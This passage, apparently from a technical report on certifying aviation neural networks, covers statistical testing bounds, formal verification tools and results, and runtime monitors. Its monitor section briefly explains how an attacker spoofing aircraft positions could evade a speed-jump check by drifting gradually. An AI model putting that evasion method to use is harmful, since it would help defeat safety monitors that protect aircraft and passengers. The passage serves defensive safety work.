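Neither version of coverage is adequate, as the bump example shows. Its three ReLU neurons are all off at one grid point and all on at the next, so tests at these two points achieve full coverage under both versions. Both tests pass, but they miss the wrong advisory halfway between them. Covering every combination of active and inactive neurons isn't enough either. Only four combinations can occur here, each in its own region of inputs, and tests at 0, 0.42, 0.58 and 1 cover them all. These tests also pass, because the failure occupies only part of two of the regions.

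The taxiing network has only 32 ReLU neurons, so the 400 undisturbed runs probably switched nearly all of them on and off, yet they did not reveal the weakness between the dashes. High coverage is therefore not evidence of robustness, although measuring coverage is still useful because a low value shows that the tests left part of the network unused.

### The bound after a run without failures

To estimate a failure rate, testers draw inputs at random from operation and count the failures. If the model fails on a random input with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

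$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. If that probability were higher, all $n$ tests would pass less than one time in 20. If one of the $n$ tests fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

Showing that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs takes 300,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails on fewer than 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. A graphics processor could run an ACAS Xu network 3 billion times within minutes, but real inputs with known correct answers are much harder to get. At the average length of the ATCO2 radio recordings, 300,000 recordings would last more than 530 hours, and 3 billion would last more than 600 years.

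Flight tests provide far fewer cases. Cost, schedule and safety limit developmental tests of collision avoidance to a small number of scripted encounters, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). The later evaluation of ACAS Xa in real operations lasted nine months, but few aircraft come close to colliding in that time.

### How the assumptions break in air traffic data

The bound assumes the tests are independent. Suppose a developer tests a trajectory predictor on 300,000 radar updates and finds no failures. If the updates are eight seconds apart and each flight lasts 40 minutes, the updates come from only 1,000 flights. A failure caused by an unusual aircraft type would probably affect a whole flight, so there are only 1,000 independent tests for such failures, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 flights rather than 1 in 100,000 updates. If all the flights took place on ten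 days, there are only ten independent tests of the weather, and the bound on the share of days with a weather-related failure is about 26%.

The test data must also represent the conditions the model will meet in operation. Suppose 1% of radio calls are badly distorted, and the people who prepared the test recordings discarded those calls because nobody could transcribe them. A model that fails on every distorted call could pass any number of tests and still fail on one call in 100 in service. Checking for such gaps is difficult. According to its final report for EASA, the MLEAP consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but none of the methods it tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all the methods needed expert interpretation.

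Finally, the model must stay the same, so retraining it after a failure resets the count of tests to zero. Adding new waypoint names to a speech recogniser can have the same effect. Even if the weights do not change, a new radar tracker may change the inputs so much that the old results no longer apply.

Someone also has to recognise each failure. If the people checking the outputs notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

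### Per input and per flight hour

The bound gives a probability per input, but aviation targets are usually rates per flight hour. A network that runs once a second processes 3,600 inputs an hour, so a failure probability of one in a billion per input would allow up to 3.6 failures per million hours. That is 3,600 times the usual limit for catastrophic failures. To meet that limit with no other protection, the network would need a failure probability below $2.8\times10^{-13}$ per input. Showing this would take about 11 trillion tests.

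This conversion assumes that every failure is a separate event and is dangerous. If wrong outputs come in runs of ten, there are a tenth as many events, but each lasts longer and is harder to recover from. A brief wrong advisory may do no harm. For collision avoidance, counting encounters makes more sense. If an aircraft had a dangerous encounter once in 10,000 flight hours, the ACAS Xa prototype's probability of 1 in 5,700 would mean about 1.7 near collisions per 100 million flight hours. An applicant therefore needs to state both how often the relevant situation occurs and how often the model fails in it.

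### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests by drawing dangerous inputs more often than they occur in operation, then correcting for this. If inputs occur with probability density $p(x)$ and the tester draws them with density $q(x)$, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Each test scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the score is multiplied by a weight, which is the input's probability density in operation divided by its density in the tests. Suppose position errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 150 feet, and a network fails only when the error exceeds 750 feet in one direction, which happens about three times in 10 million. If the tester centres the errors on 750 feet instead of zero, about half the tests fail, each with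 a tiny weight. A thousand such tests estimate the failure probability with a standard error of about 8% of its true value. Ordinary random testing would need about 600 million tests for the same precision.

The method can fail badly if the tester is wrong about which errors make the network fail. Suppose the same network also fails whenever the error is within 10 feet of zero, which happens in about 5% of real measurements. If the tester draws errors around 750 feet, such a small error comes up only once in about five million tests. A thousand tests would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would stay near three in 10 million. If the tests did include such an error, its enormous weight would dominate the result. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) criticises importance sampling for this sensitivity to a few heavily weighted samples. Running some ordinary random tests as well would reveal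 the 5% failure quickly, but not a much rarer one.

### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate based on statistical testing. An authority would publish an acceptable failure probability and a set of input perturbations. The developer would then use two tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper limit on the model's failure probability. The model would pass if this limit was no higher than the published probability. The tools need only the model's outputs, so an authority could check a product without seeing its weights.

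RoMA makes randomly changed copies of one input, typically 1,000, and records the highest score any wrong answer receives for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation can be used to calculate the probability that a wrong answer will score above a threshold such as 0.6. In an example from Levy and Katz, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059, so this probability was about 4%. Wrong answers below the threshold don't count as failures, because the system is expected to warn its operator when its confidence is that low.

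Levy and Katz found that the scores followed a normal distribution for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images. A transformation helped, but the tool still gave no result in 10% to 18% of cases. In such cases, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the perturbation set until the scores become normally distributed. But the set should depend on the errors that the sensors produce, not on what the statistical method requires.

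Even when the scores look normal, the method can't support a claimed probability of one in a billion. In a normal distribution, a value with that probability of being exceeded lies about six standard deviations above the mean, while 1,000 samples seldom reach four. The result therefore depends on the shape of the curve beyond the available data. If a pocket of wrong answers fills one ten-thousandth of the perturbation set, 1,000 random samples will miss it about 90% of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow pocket could lead to the approval of an unsafe system.

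gRoMA averages RoMA's results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average. Keeping that error below $t$, with a risk $\alpha$ of being wrong, requires

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

inputs. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate this number in advance for a target of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. It is about $2.3\times10^{18}$. Simply counting failures would take 4.6 billion tests without one. gRoMA also starts only from inputs that the model already classifies correctly, so the certificate leaves out the model's errors on unaltered inputs.

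A case study of an automatic emergency braking system for cars reports no measurements. It adopts a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours but compares this limit with the probability of failure per image. At 30 images a second, a model that barely met the limit could fail about once in 9,000 hours.

The evidence for the tools' accuracy is also weaker than Levy and Perl suggest. They report that RoMA came within 1% of exact results, and cite the ACAS Xu networks as an example of networks small enough for exact calculation. But Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, found that the exact method did not finish within 24 hours on any of the five ACAS Xu networks they tried. The 1% agreement came from six small artificial networks with failure rates between about 11% and 95%. At such rates, counting failures in 10,000 random samples would be just as accurate. An error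 of one percentage point is also ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

The first stage of the proposal doesn't depend on these tools. If an authority published a target failure probability and a perturbation set for readback checking, for example, developers would no longer choose their own figures, as they now do under EASA's guidance. If the target were 1 failure in 100,000 calls, the authority could check whether a system met it by counting errors in a few hundred thousand representative recordings.

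## What can mathematical proof show about robustness?

A proof can cover every input in a perturbation set, including the small regions that random tests and gradient searches miss. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, current tools can prove or disprove many such properties within seconds. For camera and speech networks, they can usually prove only that small changes to one recorded input do no harm. Someone also has to write the requirement as a formula, which is much easier for a distance in feet than for a picture of a runway.

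### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$y = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the requirement is that $y$ never falls below 0.7.

With interval arithmetic, which IBP uses in training, $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each neuron's output is between 0 and 0.2, and $y$ is at least $1-0.2-0.2=0.6$. Because 0.6 is only a lower bound, we still don't know whether any input takes $y$ below the required 0.7. The calculation subtracts 0.2 for both neurons, but they can't both output 0.2 for the same input, since one needs $x_1$ to be larger and the other needs $x_2$ to be larger.

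Splitting the problem into cases restores this fact. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second neuron outputs zero and $y=1-(x_1-x_2)$, which is at least 0.8. If $x_2$ is larger, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. The true minimum is therefore 0.8, and the network meets the requirement.

A tool can also split the input ranges. Cutting both ranges at 1.0 gives four squares, and interval arithmetic finds a minimum of 0.8 in each. Splitting works well for five inputs, but with 3,072 inputs, halving every range would give $2^{3072}$ boxes.

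*Bound propagation* carries limits through a network layer by layer. Intervals are the simplest limits, but the strongest tools use straight lines. When $z$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never above the line $0.5z+0.1$. One neuron receives $z=x_1-x_2$ and the other receives $-z$, so their outputs are at most $0.5z+0.1$ and $-0.5z+0.1$. The $z$ terms cancel when these limits are added, so the two outputs sum to at most 0.2, and $y$ is at least 0.8 without any splitting. The method is usually less exact than this. At $z=0$ the line allows an output of 0.1 although the neuron outputs 0, and such gaps accumulate in a deep network.

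### Sound and complete methods

A method is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can settle every question given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete, because it would never settle the example above without splitting.

Complete methods must account for whether each neuron is on or off. *Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers search for a violation, here a pair of inputs in the permitted range with $y<0.7$. They use logic to search through the cases and arithmetic to check each one. If every case leads to a contradiction, no violation exists and the requirement holds.

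*Mixed-integer programming* does the same job with a switch $a$ that can only be 0 or 1. For a neuron whose input $z$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the output $h$ must satisfy

$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le 0.2a,\quad h\le z+0.2(1-a).$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $h=z$, and setting $a=0$ forces $h=0$. An optimisation program then looks for the smallest $y$ over all inputs and switches.

Both approaches can be very slow. *Reluplex* showed that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, by converting any instance of a standard logic problem into a network. No known method solves every problem in this class quickly. In practice, most neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small perturbation set, so a tool doesn't have to split them. *Branch and bound* takes advantage of this by splitting only when necessary. It first applies bound propagation to the whole set. If the bounds are too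 loose, it splits one neuron or input and repeats the process on each part until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

### Reluplex and the ten ACAS Xu properties

In 2017, Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford applied their new SMT solver, Reluplex, to the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each. Earlier dedicated tools could handle networks with at most about 20.

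The solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the output after it, and lets their values violate the ReLU function at first. It then fixes these violations one by one, and splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after fixing it five times. Each split also narrows the bounds on other neurons. Often, the solver needed to split only about 10% of the neurons.

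General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight simple queries, each with a four-hour limit, two SMT solvers answered none, two others answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three. The new solver answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each.

The main experiment tested ten properties. The times below exclude runs that the solver didn't finish.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
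|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 h |
| 2 | In similar encounters, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 h |
| 3 | With the intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 h |
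| 4 | The same rule for another set of encounters ahead | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 h |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 h |
| 6 | The advice is consistent within a given region | 1 | Proved | 50 h |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8 | With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 h |
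| 9 | The advice is consistent within a given region | 1 | Proved | 28 h |
| 10 | The advice is consistent within a given region | 1 | Proved | 5.5 h |

The finished runs took a total of about ten days of computing. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an encounter in which the network contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

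By contrast, the researchers later judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The solver had worked correctly, but the requirement was stricter than the system needed. Someone who knows collision avoidance has to judge whether a requirement is too strict, because the solver only checks the network against the formula.

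They also tested local robustness around five arbitrary encounters in one network. For three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in any scaled input altered the advisory. For the other two, the solver found changes of up to 0.05 that altered the advisory, but proved that no change of up to 0.025 (about 1,500 feet of range and 9 degrees of angle) did. Running time rose steeply with the size of the changes allowed, from 6 seconds at 0.01 to four hours at 0.1 for one encounter.

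### What the tools can do in 2026

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main benchmarks.

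The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed.

| Networks | Weights and biases | Inputs | Problems | Most solved by one tool |
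|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace component-life predictors | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |

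Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the 116-second limit, so they settled the cases that the 2017 solver had left unfinished. The first 45 problems in the results appear to test property 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT proved each in one to three seconds, whereas the 2017 solver averaged 2.7 hours for those it finished. Faster hardware accounts for part of this gain.

The competition also shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, used a gradient search and bound propagation without splitting. It proved 54 ACAS Xu properties, compared with 139 for the leading tools.

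The overall success rate of 94% does not predict how often the tools would succeed on a new aviation network. The rate was raised by one benchmark of very small text classifiers, which supplied nearly a third of the problems, and by the teams' freedom to tune their tools. Other benchmarks lowered it because their designers had removed the easy cases. The VGG-16 result also shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer neurons undecided than a change to the whole image.

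Some robustness questions remain hard to decide even for networks trained to make proof easier. In a preliminary run on six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 5% of 60,000 robustness questions within 1,000 seconds each. The highest failure rate for a single network was 14%. The competition used 60 problems from this collection, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool solved 63% of them.

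### ForMuLA and the component-life predictors

The Collins Aerospace benchmark comes close to what an approval authority might see. In April 2023, EASA and Collins published ForMuLA, a joint study of formal methods. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, they looked for places in the design of machine learning systems, particularly neural networks, where developers could use mathematical proof. EASA links the study to its objectives LM-11 and LM-12, which cover the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. In a presentation of Collins's work, Cofer (2023) said one of the project's goals was to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance, which matches EASA's later wording in Issue 02.

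The study's practical example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Collins also supplied networks for this task to the competition, with three kinds of property:

- If 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, the estimate stays within set limits.
- If readings shift steadily in one direction, the estimate responds in the expected direction.
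- If the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in a stated range.

The property held in 45 of the 62 problems and failed in 17, and seven tools settled all 62. These results show that the tools can separate properties that hold from those that fail on networks of this size. The violations don't necessarily mean that the networks were unfit for use, since Collins deliberately varied the difficulty and a 40% change is large.

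In air traffic control, this evidence applies best to trajectory prediction. A predictor also takes in a series of measurements and outputs a quantity, so its developer could state a tolerance in feet and attempt a similar proof. Such a proof would be much harder for a speech recogniser. The competition's vision transformers have the same basic design as wav2vec 2.0, and the best undisputed result on them was 61.5% at a change of 1/255. Those transformers had at most 76,000 weights and biases, and wav2vec 2.0 has about 4,000 times as many.

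### Wrong proofs and rounding

Proof tools are software and can contain errors. Ladner and colleagues penalised NeuralSAT 94 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, although it finished fourth. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Agate received 955 penalties, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

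Unlike a counterexample, a claim that no counterexample exists is hard to check. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer says this isn't a sound proof, yet the tool earned full marks for 115 ACAS Xu properties because its answers happened to be right.

The competition can also miss wrong proofs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It received no penalty on these problems, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so false results would be hard to detect. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and its 200 results need independent confirmation. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an applicant could at least use two tools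 that don't share code.

Rounding causes a different gap, because most proof methods are based on exact arithmetic but computers store a limited number of digits. In ordinary single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. So two computers that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can get slightly different scores from the same weights. *Reluplex* used rounded arithmetic for speed and regularly corrected the accumulated error. This increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee that they were sound.

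Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the input limits, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the permitted set. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to obey the limits exactly. If the output misses the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary still depend on how a particular computer does the arithmetic.

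A developer can allow for this by proving a stronger property than the one required. In the earlier example, converting the network could shift each advisory's cost by up to 0.002, so a proof about the original network would need to show that the best advisory leads by more than 0.004. The developer also has to establish the 0.002 limit for the computer in the aircraft or control centre, because a proof tool doesn't measure it. The new format for stating competition problems allows properties that involve several networks, so a developer could instead use a tool to compare the original and converted networks.

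### Inputs between the proofs

A local proof covers one box of inputs. If each of the five ACAS Xu inputs spans one unit, a box that extends 0.01 in each direction fills $0.02^5$ of the domain, or about three parts in a billion. Ten thousand such proofs would cover at most about 0.003% of the domain. Covering all of it with boxes of this size would take 312.5 million proofs for each network, and some would fail because the advisory must change somewhere in the domain.

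Properties such as never advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead avoid this problem by covering a large region at once. Another option is to compare the network with the lookup table, box by box. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes an earlier study that did this for 304,000 boxes, with the time to loss of vertical separation at zero and both aircraft at fixed speeds. The study's two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and the system used the table's answers where the tools couldn't confirm agreement.

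Dividing each speed into ten bands and repeating this for all 45 networks would produce about 1.4 billion boxes. At a millisecond per box, the computation would take 16 days, which is feasible for a safety-critical product. No comparable division exists for a network with 150,528 camera inputs.

*Reluplex* also tried to prove robustness across a whole domain by placing two copies of a network side by side and checking whether any two nearby inputs could produce very different scores. This doubles the number of neurons and removes the restriction to a small box. The method succeeded only for small networks.

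### Successive decisions

Even if every proof about single advisories succeeds, the aircraft can still collide, because its path depends on the sequence of advisories. Suppose an intruder approaches head-on, and turning left or right would work equally well. A network that alternated between the two turns every second would never advise "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would keep flying almost straight towards the intruder.

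*Closed-loop reachability* examines the network together with the motion of the aircraft:

1. Divide the possible encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a proof tool to list every advisory that the network could give there.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate everywhere the aircraft could be at the next update, given limits on how they fly.
4. Mark every cell that these positions touch, and repeat from there.

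If no marked cell ever touches the collision zone, no encounter within the assumed limits can end in a collision. If a marked cell does touch it, a collision may still be impossible, because the calculation may combine movements that can't occur together.

At 200 feet per second, an aircraft needs about 14 seconds of steady weak turning, or about 10 seconds of strong turning, to move 500 feet sideways, the horizontal distance in the definition of a near mid-air collision. If a cell contains encounters with both left and right advisories, the analysis has to allow for switching between them and may report a collision that the network would never cause. Smaller cells reduce these false alarms but take more computing time.

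*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that an early analysis of this kind proved avoidance properties for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns (HCAS) and one that advises climbs and descents (VCAS). The result from Irfan and colleagues described earlier, that aircraft following the advisories would not collide, supports the same conclusion. These are the strongest safety results for neural networks in this field because they concern collisions rather than scores. But HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds, and a proof holds only for the flying behaviour it assumes, so it does not cover an intruder that turns more sharply or a pilot who responds later than the model allows.

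The same paper cites a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance that found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems. Fewer developers also work on closed-loop tools. Only four tools took part in a separate competition for networks that control moving systems (Sasaki, 2026).

The taxiing benchmark in the larger competition links the two kinds of analysis. Its designers replaced the controller with a simple linear formula in each small region of aircraft positions and angles. The proof tools then checked whether the real network stayed within a stated margin of the formula, and nine of them confirmed or refuted this in all 60 cases. A closed-loop analysis can use the formula and its margin in place of the network, which makes the calculation much easier.

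### Requirements for pictures and speech

The condition "the intruder is directly ahead" can be written as limits on a distance and an angle, but nobody can write a similar formula for all pixel values that show a runway. Proofs about neural networks that process camera images therefore usually start from a particular photograph and cover only small changes to it.

The taxiing benchmark avoids this by putting an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings, so a tool can check whole ranges of positions. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Real images may contain shadows or markings that it cannot produce, so the developer has to test separately how closely the two match.

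Another benchmark, MetaRoom, models the movement of an indoor camera. It uses calculated limits on how much each pixel can vary as the camera moves, and lets the pixels vary independently within those limits. The best tools solved 99% of the problems, but the permitted movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, much less than an aircraft on approach moves between two images.

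A proof of robustness also needs a definition of acceptable output. For a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, the output is acceptable if at least one bounding box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The best tool solved 92% of the verification problems that used this definition. The definition doesn't limit how far the box may move, so a landing system would need a further requirement on position.

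With spoken or written language, it is also difficult to decide which changes preserve the meaning. A benchmark called safeNLP takes sentences such as medical questions, makes altered versions of each, and uses a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers. It then draws the smallest box around each group and checks whether a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside. The classifier did so for 418 boxes and gave a wrong answer somewhere in 662.

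Neither answer necessarily holds for real sentences. A violation may lie at a point in the box that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside a verified box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. Similarly, a proof that covered only the part of a radio system that extracts commands would miss errors made earlier by the speech recogniser, such as turning "five" into "nine".

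### A guarantee from noisy votes

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input described earlier, works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. Its guarantee follows from a worst case. Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies gives the winning answer. The arrangement most vulnerable to a shift is a flat boundary with the winning answer on one side and a rival on the other. If the boundary is a distance $d$ away and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $p=\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Moving the input a distance $r$ towards the boundary changes the winning share to

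$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $r<d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other arrangement with the same $p$ withstands at least this shift.

The guarantee is probabilistic only because the system has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. A 0.1% risk means there is a 0.1% chance that the system has overestimated $p$. If it hasn't, no change within the radius can alter the majority answer, even one chosen deliberately to do so. RoMA's estimate is much weaker, because it gives the share of random changes that cause a failure and doesn't rule out harmful ones.

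Using more copies enlarges the radius only slowly. At a 0.1% risk, 100 copies that all agree guarantee a radius of 1.5 times $\sigma$, and a million guarantee about 4.3 times $\sigma$. More noise enlarges the radius faster but can change the answers. Suppose a strong turn is correct only within a 400-foot band of ranges, a weak turn is correct on both sides, and the noise has a standard deviation of 600 feet. Even in the middle of the band, only 26% of the noisy copies fall inside it, so the vote never advises the strong turn. The guarantee would then apply to the wrong advisory. For a network with only five inputs, a developer can avoid this by using an exact proof instead.

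For large networks, the competition tools NNV and n2v offer another statistical method, *conformal prediction*, which runs the network on sample inputs and calculates a range that should contain the output with a stated probability. That probability applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the samples, so a rare harmful input can still exist inside the perturbation set.

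## Can a monitor detect bad inputs and outputs in operation?

A *runtime monitor* checks a model's inputs, internal values or outputs while the model is in use, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Monitors are good at catching physical contradictions, such as runway corners that don't fit the runway's known shape, but much worse at identifying which inputs a network will get wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied a combination of three monitors to runway images. Together, the monitors caught about half of the network's errors but also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly.

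### Why most alarms are false

The detection rate $d$ is the share of bad inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of good inputs that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common bad inputs are. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is bad, then

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one input in 100,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 95% of bad inputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 inputs, the monitor will raise on average 0.95 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm has less than a 0.1% chance of being true. At one input a second, the monitor raises 36 false alarms an hour, while a bad input arrives about once in 28 hours. Controllers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The monitor would also miss a bad input about once in 560 hours.

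The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 for half of the alarms to be genuine. Demonstrating this rate takes about 315,000 independent good inputs without an alarm, by the $3/n$ rule for tests without a failure.

False alarms tend to come in runs, because an unusual runway is still unusual in the next image. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore probably helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, in which case three in a row would occur about once in 280 hours.

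### Inputs that pass every range check

The simplest monitor checks whether inputs are within the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). For landing, Dario and colleagues required the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set angles of the approach path. Their monitor would measure the distance and angles with sensors other than the camera, such as satellite navigation, so a misleading camera image couldn't affect it. Such rules are also easy to verify. The researchers found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the LARD dataset were inside the domain.

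Range checks examine each value separately, so they miss unusual combinations. Suppose a trajectory predictor has learned from airliners, which mostly fly faster at higher altitudes. An aircraft that is high and slow may be within both limits and still be unlike anything in the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures this:

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average training input and $\Sigma$ describes how the values vary together. For two values with a correlation of $\rho$, measured in standard deviations from their averages as $z_1$ and $z_2$, it becomes

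$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose altitude and speed have a correlation of 0.9. An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a $D^2$ of 2.4. A second aircraft at the same altitude, but with a speed 1.5 standard deviations below average, has a $D^2$ of 45. If the data are normally distributed, only 1% of training inputs have a $D^2$ above 9.2, so a threshold of 9.2 would pass the first aircraft and flag the second.

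This works for a few numbers, but a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432, and Cima and colleagues warn that many such methods work poorly in such high dimensions. Developers therefore reduce the image to a few properties, such as brightness and contrast. An image with unusual properties is unusual, but one with ordinary properties may still be unlike the training data. Preprocessing can also hide problems. Software that brightens a dark image to a standard level makes it pass a brightness check without restoring the detail lost to darkness.

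A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the nearest training examples, but it is difficult to decide how far is too far. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes a NASA approach that could help. Researchers built a series of test sets at increasing distances from the training set and looked for the point where performance fell. They also kept test images well apart in time from training images taken from the same video. Tests of a monitor need the same precaution, because neighbouring frames are almost copies and make results look too good.

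An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If it is trained on normal images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor uses the average squared difference between the original and the copy as its score. This average can miss a small but important object. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that fills one pixel of a 12-megapixel image. If the copy omits the helicopter, the average barely changes. They also describe an automated taxiing system that used an autoencoder to check the camera images, but the system's designers did not trust the autoencoder to enforce safety.

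### Falsified positions and impossible jumps

Surveillance data are easier to check because different sensors measure the same aircraft. Suppose the difference between an aircraft's ADS-B position and its radar position, in a given direction, normally has a standard deviation of 400 feet, and the monitor raises an alarm above 1,200 feet. A false position three miles away triggers the alarm at once. A false shift of 300 feet triggers it in only about 1.2% of comparisons, compared with 0.27% when the position has not been falsified. Even that 0.27% produces about 24 false alarms an hour if 20 aircraft are each compared every eight seconds.

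Averaging ten comparisons and tightening the threshold to match would raise detection of the 300-foot shift to about 26%. Longer averaging would help more if the errors were independent. But the 0.1-degree radar bearing error described earlier shifts the measured position of an aircraft 60 nautical miles away by about 600 feet in every comparison, so averaging would not remove it. A monitor sensitive enough to detect the 300-foot shift would raise alarms there for aircraft reporting their true positions. These rates are calculated from assumed errors, not measured in a trial, but they show why the model itself has to withstand small shifts.

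A monitor can also check whether inputs are consistent over time. In the attack on the conflict resolution agent by Wang and colleagues, the attacker recalculated the input changes at every attacked step. If those changes corresponded to up to three nautical miles, as in the earlier conversion, another aircraft could appear to jump by miles between updates, and a simple limit on aircraft speed would expose the attack. An attacker who expected this check could move the false position away from the true one gradually. With 20 knots of extra speed, the false position would be a nautical mile off after three minutes, and no single step would look abnormal.

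A monitor can detect even a smooth false track by comparing a message's arrival times at several ground receivers. Radio signals travel about 1,000 feet per microsecond, so the differences between arrival times show where the transmitter is, regardless of the position given in the message.

### Patterns inside the network

A monitor can also examine the values that a network computes on the way to its answer. Dario and colleagues used a *box monitor*, which works like this:

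1. Run the network on the training images and record the values in one layer for each runway it detects.
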